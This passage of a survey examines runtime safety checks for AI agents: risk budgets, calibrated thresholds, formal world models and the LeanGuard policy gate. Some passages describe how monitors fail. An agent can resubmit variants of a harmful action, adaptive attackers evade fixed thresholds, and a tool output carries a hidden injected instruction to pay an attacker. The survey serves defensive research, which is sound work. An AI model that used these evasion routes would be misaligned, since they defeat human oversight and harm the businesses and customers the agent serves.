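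Without routing by reversibility, CASEL can only verify, and harmful runs rise to 15.53 per cent. This result follows almost entirely from the assumed numbers. If serious failures occur independently and verification leaves 42 per cent of them, verifying every action would reduce the rate of harmful runs only from 32.76 to about 15.4 per cent, so no allocation rule could do much better with that check alone.

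Zhang and colleagues chose the failure probabilities and the effects of the checks rather than measuring them on real agents. The simulation therefore ranks ways of distributing checks under those assumptions, but does not estimate how many accidents CASEL would prevent in use. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's share of harmful runs tripled to 21 per cent, against 24.3 per cent for the uncertainty gate. CASEL still had fewer harmful runs, but it lost most of its advantage. They plan to measure the effects of real checks on existing agent benchmarks.

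The least expected result concerns the risk budget, which adds up the estimated risk of the actions that run directly and requires a check once the total for the run reaches a limit. With the same amount of computing, it raised the share of harmful runs from 7.02 to 11.82 per cent. A budget that runs out late in a run forces checks on low-risk actions, which use computing time that would have prevented more harm elsewhere. The estimates were also below the true risk on 54 per cent of the steps that ran directly, so the total was not a reliable limit.

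### Pricing each action against a reserve

An insurer also keeps a running total, but sets money aside for what each risk might cost instead of its average cost. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to tool calls. A fixed rule sorts every call into one of seven classes, from reading data to making commitments that bind outsiders. The four riskiest classes each have a safe default. For example, the system records a proposed table deletion instead of carrying it out, and drafts a large refund for a person to approve instead of paying it.

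Before a risky tool call runs, the software makes a cautious estimate of how much more loss the call could cause than its safe default. If the estimate fits within the remaining reserve, the software deducts it and issues a permit for exactly that call. The permit becomes invalid if the relevant data change before the call runs. If the estimate exceeds the reserve, the safe default takes effect or a person decides.

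Across the four settings Chen compared, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' consequential actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22, so no single reserve would suit all agents. These figures measure how much freedom a reserve gives agents, not how much harm it prevents. The negative result for CASEL's budget doesn't directly apply here, because a full reserve triggers a safe default, whereas CASEL does more checking when its budget runs out.

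The reserve covers the losses of a whole run with probability at least 1 − α if the amount set aside for each action covers that action's loss with probability at least 1 − α_s and the α_s sum to at most α. If a 5 per cent risk is spread evenly over 100 actions, each amount must cover its action's loss with 99.95 per cent probability. Setting an amount from past data alone would take at least 1,999 comparable actions.

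### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Chen's prices and DreamGuard's thresholds both rely on conformal prediction, a method for setting limits from past cases without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose engineers have 99 safe runs and will accept false alarms in 10 per cent of safe runs. They sort the highest risk score from each run from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold. If a new safe run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 10 per cent.

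The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. It also covers only what engineers calibrated. DreamGuard's thresholds come from safe runs, so they limit false alarms but do not guarantee a limit on the share of dangerous actions that get through.

Limiting the share of violations that a guard misses requires labelled examples of violations, which are scarcer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that with n such examples, a guard can guarantee a miss rate below about 1/(n + 1) only by blocking everything. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1 per cent without blocking everything therefore requires at least 99 labelled violations.

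Steps within a run influence each other, so long runs do not supply many independent examples either. Zhang and colleagues used one step from each of 40,000 simulated runs to certify a limit on the average loss from directly executed actions. The true average was 0.0048, but the smallest limit they could certify without restricting the agent further was 0.015, because the allowance for chance alone was about 0.010. Halving that allowance takes four times as many runs.

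### Agents that adapt and attackers

Exchangeability fails when an agent gets new tools or new kinds of work. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard's false-alarm rate rose from 3.7 per cent on SafetyDrift to 29.4 per cent on AgentDojo. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrated a guard on three sets of tools and tested it on a fourth, and the guarantee did not extend there.

The error can also make a guard too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) sets limits on the cost of agents' work. A limit, calibrated on short conversations to hold in 90 per cent of cases, held in 98.8 per cent of long ones, so it was looser than necessary.

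An agent can cause such a shift itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents' actions change their environment and create feedback loops. Blocking an action can also cause a shift, because the agent then proposes something else. If a guard misses 5 per cent of harmful proposals and an agent submits five independent versions of the same harmful action, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. An attacker who learns from each refusal would succeed more often. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, attacks that adapted to the guard evaded a fixed threshold.

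The shift may not be visible in the input. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines groups of language models that discuss a question. Pressure from the other models changes a model's scores even though the question stays the same, so a threshold calibrated without that pressure loses its guarantee. A monitor that compares new tasks with old ones would not detect the change.

Engineers can keep adjusting the threshold during operation. In *Green SARC*, this brought the limit back to its 90 per cent target. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a method designed to stay within a risk limit at every moment, using streams of medical and mathematics questions, some deliberately arranged in an adversarial order. The new method never exceeded its limit, but several standard methods exceeded theirs in all ten repetitions on some streams.

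These repairs work well when feedback on errors arrives quickly. A mathematics answer can be marked at once, but the recipient of a leaked file may never mention it, so the software would record the leak as a success and might make its threshold more lenient. An attacker could exploit this by starting with harmless requests. Engineers therefore have good reason to require a person's approval for irreversible actions that send data or money to outsiders, whatever the score.

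## Which techniques carry over to software plans and which depend on physics

A software agent can usually wait for a person's approval before deleting a file, but a car that detects a child in the road cannot wait. However, software lacks most of the physical regularities that make a car's risk calculable. Some techniques therefore transfer to software plans with little change, while others lose the inputs they depend on.

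### What motion provides

Tyre grip limits a car's movement, so its possible positions one second from now cover only a few metres, and a planner can ignore everything outside that area. A software agent has no comparable limit. One command can delete ten rows or ten billion, and an email can reach customers on another continent before anyone reads the log.

Motion is also continuous, so the gap between two cars passes through every intermediate value before it reaches zero. This is why time to collision can give a warning. A file's sharing setting changes from private to public in one step, so a monitor has to infer the danger beforehand from other evidence, such as the file's contents and what the agent intends to do with it.

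Collisions that a car can still prevent by braking are usually a few seconds away, but deleting a backup may do no harm until a disk fails six months later. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in between, a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Nothing is wrong when the agent leaves, but the danger grows with time, so a monitor can use a timer. A timer doesn't work for the deleted backup because the monitor can't know when someone will need it.

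Kinetic energy gives a rough estimate of how severe any collision will be, but the size of a deletion is a much worse guide to its severity. A gigabyte of deleted cached images may take a few minutes to recompute, while deleting a few bytes may destroy the only key to a company's encrypted archive. The harm depends on who owns the data, whether another copy exists and what the owner needed it for.

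Stopping usually makes a car safer, but a software agent that stops between two related changes can leave things worse than if it had made both or neither. If it stops after withdrawing money from one account and before paying it into another, the money is missing from both. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about switching off the controller of a moving car, and calls for any such system to have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

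### What software provides instead

Unlike a car, which cannot test a crash beforehand, a software agent can often test a command before running it for real. Some tools offer a dry run, which lists what a command would change without changing it. Where no dry run exists, engineers can often run the command on a copy of the data.

Many databases also support transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the withdrawal and the deposit form one transaction, an agent that stops halfway leaves both balances as they were. Within the database, this gives software a better fallback than a car has, because a car can only stop where it is.

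Software can also log every tool call exactly, whereas a car's recording contains only what its sensors detected. There is also often time for slow checks before a software action. A 19-second check would be useless in a car moving at 15 m/s, which would travel 285 metres in that time, but the delay hardly matters before a file deletion.

These advantages apply only to systems that the operator controls. Testing a plan on a copy of a database doesn't show how customers would react to an email. Correcting a wrong price doesn't undo the orders people placed while the website displayed it. The server log records that a message was sent, but not who forwarded it.

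Rehearsals can also go out of date if other programs change the database before the real run. CASEL, which weighs each call's probability of error against its consequence, includes a rule for re-reading data that may be stale, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this rule in their simulation.

### The techniques compared

| Technique | What it needs | What software offers instead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
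| Safe distance | Positions, speeds, and limits on braking and acceleration | Holding periods before an action takes effect | Does not carry over, except as a margin of time |
| Time to collision and similar metrics | A quantity that shrinks steadily before harm | A few such quantities, such as free disk space or remaining budget | Rarely carries over |
| Reachable sets with a fail-safe plan | Limits on what anyone can do next, and a safe state | Access rights, transactions and rollback | Carries over where the limits are exact |
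| Expected severity | Collision probability, and severity from impact speed | Error rates, and consequences that people score | The formula carries over, but the severity scale does not |
| Extrapolation from near misses | A metric with a known value at the moment of a crash | Counts of blocked or reversed actions | Counting carries over, but extrapolation does not |
| Bow-tie diagram with hazard rates | Frequencies of threats and success rates of barriers | Permissions, tests and backups as barriers, and logs to count from | Carries over, if engineers count per plan |
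| Markov chain | A few states that capture the relevant past, and many recorded runs | Complete logs and repeatable runs | Carries over if the states are well chosen |
| Learned prediction of the next state | Training data that resemble the situation in use | Dry runs and copies that show the real result | Often unnecessary inside the operator's own systems |
| Runtime monitor of assumptions | Measurements that reveal a broken assumption | Logs and direct queries | Carries over |

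Access rights can take the place of reachable sets. If an agent's account can write to two tables and has no network access, those two tables contain everything it can change directly. A car's reachable set grows quickly with time, but this set stays the same as long as the agent cannot gain more rights. If the account can run arbitrary programs or create other accounts, the set of possible effects becomes too large to be useful.

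Engineers should usually measure a software agent's hazard rate in accidents per plan rather than per hour. Collisions per hour works for a car because the car meets pedestrians whether or not its software does anything new. Most of the danger from an agent comes from its own actions, so an agent that works ten times as fast with the same risk per plan will cause ten times as many accidents per hour.

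Extrapolation from near misses fails for software plans because software has no common scale for how close an action came to disaster. A car that missed another by half a second came closer to a crash than one that missed by two seconds. But when a guard blocks two deletions, engineers can't measure which came closer to disaster, so they have no excesses over a threshold to fit a distribution to.

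### One plan, four methods

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old backups, change the schema (table structure) of its customer database, and then email all customers about new features. In the calculations below, a dagger (†) marks an invented value. The tests of ProbGuard, SafetyDrift, DreamGuard and CASEL measured none of these quantities, so an engineer would have to measure or guess them.

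**Safe distance.** The plan has no distance to measure, so the nearest equivalent is time. The company must keep a good copy of its data for as long as a fault in the new schema could stay hidden, plus the time it takes to restore the data. If a fault could stay hidden for 45 days† and restoring takes 1 day†, the company must keep the copy made before the change for 46 days.

The sum resembles the stopping formula, in which the gap has to cover reaction and braking. The road and the tyres determine a car's braking distance, but nothing limits how long a wrong value can sit in a column that someone reads once a year. Engineers can create a limit with a nightly consistency check, but only for the faults it detects. They can also hold the emails in a queue for half an hour, but no margin remains once the emails are sent.

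In this **bow-tie diagram**, the top event is a schema change that corrupts customer data. The barriers are a rehearsal on a copy, which can prevent the corruption, and a restore from backup, which can prevent permanent loss. Suppose the change would corrupt data in 15 per cent† of plans, the rehearsal catches 80 per cent† of these faults, and restoring works in 98 per cent† of cases. The probability of permanent loss is then 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0006, or 6 plans in 10,000.

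The agent might also delete a recent backup along with the old ones. If this happens in 3 per cent† of plans, restoring fails with probability 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.049, and permanent loss rises to about 15 plans in 10,000. Deleting the backups first weakens a barrier that the schema change depends on. The agent should therefore change the schema, have the result checked and only then delete the backups. This conclusion is more useful than the probabilities, and it holds whatever their values are.

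As with ReSonAte's barriers on black ice, multiplying failure probabilities is wrong if one cause defeats several barriers. An agent that mistook the production database for a test copy would rehearse on the real data and might delete the real backups as if they were test files. If this causes a permanent loss in 0.1 per cent† of plans, it adds 10 losses per 10,000 plans, more than the 6 that the diagram gives for the safer order. Such shared causes are probably common for agents, because a single model chooses the actions, runs the tests and interprets the results.

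A small Markov chain needs only two predicates, one for whether a recent backup exists and one for whether the data are intact. The unsafe state is the one in which both are false. In the stove example of Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 31 of 184 recorded transitions out of one state led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85 per cent.

Suppose that in 40 recorded runs† the agent never deleted a recent backup but corrupted data 6 times†. The estimated probability of deletion then comes entirely from the smoothing constant. Adding 1 to each count gives 1/42 for the deletion and 7/42 for the corruption, so the probability of reaching the unsafe state is about 0.4 per cent. Adding 0.1 instead lowers it to about 0.04 per cent.

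Engineers can collect more data with copies than they could for a car. If about 3,000 runs produced no deletions, they could be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a deletion is below 1 in 1,000. At 2 minutes† per run on 20 copies in parallel, that takes five hours. The result would apply only to this agent with these instructions and this database. It would also provide no information about the email, because the copies have no customers.

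**Probability times consequence.** Suppose each call has a 15 per cent† chance of being wrong. The results below use Zhang and colleagues' cost formula and their assumed figures for each check's cost and the number of errors it leaves. The lowest cost in each row is in bold.

| Call | Consequence | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 0.9† | 0.135 | 0.077 | Not available | **0.059** |
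| Change schema, recent backup exists | 0.5† | 0.075 | 0.052 | **0.044** | Not available |
| Change schema, no backup | 1.0† | 0.150 | 0.083 | Not available | **0.060** |
| Email all customers | 0.7† | 0.105 | 0.064 | Not available | **0.058** |

The schema change is reversible only while a backup exists, so its score depends on whether the backup has already been deleted. CASEL would account for this only if someone had programmed its severity scaling to check for a backup.

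CASEL's ban on sandboxes for irreversible actions is too strict for the schema change, because an engineer can rehearse the change on a copy of the database even if nobody could undo it on the real one.

The recommendations depend on the invented error rate of 15 per cent. At 5 per cent, CASEL would send none of these calls to a person, and it would run the schema change directly if a backup existed. Adding up expected losses is more reliable here than the corresponding calculation for collisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that expected losses add up even when the errors are related, so a plan's total expected loss is the sum over its calls, provided that engineers score each call in the state that the earlier calls left.

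### The dispute over explicit world models

The example depends on numbers because nobody has equations for what happens after a deletion or an email. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to build models that fill this gap. They propose that an AI system's outputs should take effect only after passing through three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
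- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or gives a limit on the probability that it does not

Online verification of cars already fits this scheme. The equations of motion and the limits on other road users form the world model, avoiding collisions is the specification, and the software that checks each trajectory is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues believe the same approach can work far beyond physical control, for example in translating program code, managing data centres and screening DNA orders.

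One scale ranks world models from 0 to 5. At level 0, there is no model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, which roughly describes guards that use a language model to predict what a tool call will do. At level 3, experts have audited every cause and effect in the model. At level 4, the model is proved to follow from the laws of physics.

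Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so perfect verification of the code would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

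Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a model would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's starting state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

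#### Replies to the objection

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and answered that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. For 100 steps, that bound is about 90 per cent if ε is 0.001 and 37 per cent if ε is 0.01. The reply is sound, but someone has to measure ε, and nobody has a good way to do that for the effects of emails on customers.

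They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This addresses the objection that models can be wrong, but not the objection that some domains have no usable model. For example, a company may have no model of how customers behave, but it can still send 100 test emails and count the complaints.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal with sound overapproximation. For example, a model can correctly show that a temperature is below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. For the virus, Ammann thinks it would be enough to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, and to refuse the sequence if so, without simulating a body. This check would also block some useful gene therapies.

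This caution is much more restrictive for actions that involve people. Someone who receives an email might do almost anything, so a model that allowed for every possibility would block every email. Software for cars has the same problem with reachable sets and keeps them small by assuming that other drivers obey traffic law. No comparable law limits what customers do with a message. A reader of Ammann's reply asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann had already conceded in the essay that the approach suits well-understood domains such as electricity grids, and that natural language is too open for it.

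Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic whose talk Ammann was answering, wrote in the same discussion that claims of feasible and informative overapproximations were "risible". He also thought that monitoring a system at run time was pointless if one believed in the guarantee. This second criticism is weak, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions needs a monitor that can detect when an assumption fails. His stronger complaint is that supporters cite dangerous general AI to argue that the approach is important, but narrow, closed domains to argue that it is feasible.

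#### Can AI write the models?

Ammann mainly hopes to extend the approach by using AI to help experts write models faster. Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs but sees little evidence that it can supply the models. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* by asking five language models to turn written descriptions of situations into formal models that list the participants, their possible actions and the probable results.

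For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of 135 generated models passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 of those 134 matched the researchers' reference model. Agreement with the reference averaged an F1 score of 0.37. The most common error was adding structure that the reference did not contain. In open-ended situations, which have no single correct answer, only 104 of 135 models passed the consistency check.

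A mismatch is not always an error, because a model that splits one state into two may still describe the game correctly. The researchers also counted only first attempts and switched off the language models' extended reasoning. But the games were far simpler than the behavior of a company's customers. Running without errors is evidently little assurance that a model describes the right situation, so a verifier that relied on such a model could prove a harmful plan safe.

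Two other recent works favour modest aims. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that a guarantee covering every possible goal becomes empty because a few hard goals determine its strength. It proposes certifying only the transitions where a model is demonstrably accurate. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning, execution and updates.

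The research programme that Dalrymple founded at ARIA, a British government research agency, had funded work on guarantees for physical systems. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme widened its scope to software and hardware verification. Dalrymple said one reason was faster feedback in information technology, and he named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration.

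In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann made cybersecurity the programme's initial focus in May 2026 and listed transaction managers, which coordinate database changes, among the possible applications. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. The two sides therefore disagree less about verifying software than about verifying systems in the physical world.

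### Domains with exact rules

Dickson's objection has much less force when a rule defines what happens instead of describing it. A weather model approximates the weather, whereas a server uses its table of access rights to determine who may open a file. If the server works correctly, a proof about the table is also a proof about what the server will allow.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues built a gate of this kind for tool calls in *LEANGUARD* (2026). Engineers write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A call runs only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it and no necessary information is missing. The rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

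In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction for a shop's agent to charge the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card doesn't belong to the customer's account. The agent can't bypass the check by claiming that the customer agreed, because the gate accepts evidence only from the shop's systems. *NOMOS* (2026) applies the same principle in software that turns written company policies into rules. Its gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

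Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows only calls that satisfy the policy. They tested it with five language models on customer-service tasks in retail, aviation and telecoms. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and with it they carried out none. The success rate fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when LeanGuard only refused calls, and to 70.9 per cent when it also reported the broken rule to the agent. The second drop was not statistically significant.

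In a separate test with attackers, the share of successful direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. Much of this drop came from forbidding every change to the data, which also cut the agents' success on harmless tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent overall. In telecoms, where the harmless tasks required no changes, success on them stayed the same. The attack result therefore does not show how well the gate separates good changes from bad ones.

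The proof depends on the gate receiving correct information about the database, every call with consequences passing through the gate, and the policy expressing what the company wants. Proofs for cars also depend on assumptions about the world, but engineers can check these three more easily. They can query the database directly and remove the agent's access to everything except the gate.

A wrong policy is harder to detect. *ActGov* (2026) describes each possible action with a fixed set of fields, each with a limited number of values. A solver can then search all combinations for an action that the policy would allow and a security requirement forbids. If it finds one, people know where to correct the policy before the agent starts work. The search can only find conflicts with requirements that someone has written down. Ammann's 2026 programme document argues more generally that as AI takes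 over more of the proving, people have to concentrate on checking the specifications.

In the backup plan, such a gate could block the deletion of any backup until the new schema has passed its checks and the company has successfully restored a later backup. It could also require the schema change to run as a single transaction where the database supports this, and block the email until a person has approved its exact text and recipient list. These rules don't require probabilities, and they enforce the safer order from the bow-tie diagram even if the agent proposes a different one.

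Exact rules do not cover everything software can do. In the attack tests, 13 per cent of the calls that LeanGuard stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands, which can run almost any program. A reader of Dickson's essay gives a harder case, in which a program sends ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Developers can prove how their own program behaves, but to prove it harmless to every other system they would need a description of all those systems.

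Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. For an agent, this means replacing its shell with a tool that deletes one named backup. The agent becomes less flexible, but the gate can check each deletion exactly.

Even so, the gate cannot check whether the email's text is misleading or would alarm customers. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the parts of the company policies that a gate can enforce, then asked a language model to judge whether the agents had broken the full written policies. The model flagged 9.7 per cent of the conversations without the gate and 5.6 to 6.5 per cent with it. These figures are approximate because the model can make mistakes, but they suggest that many of the violations involved rules that nobody had formalised.
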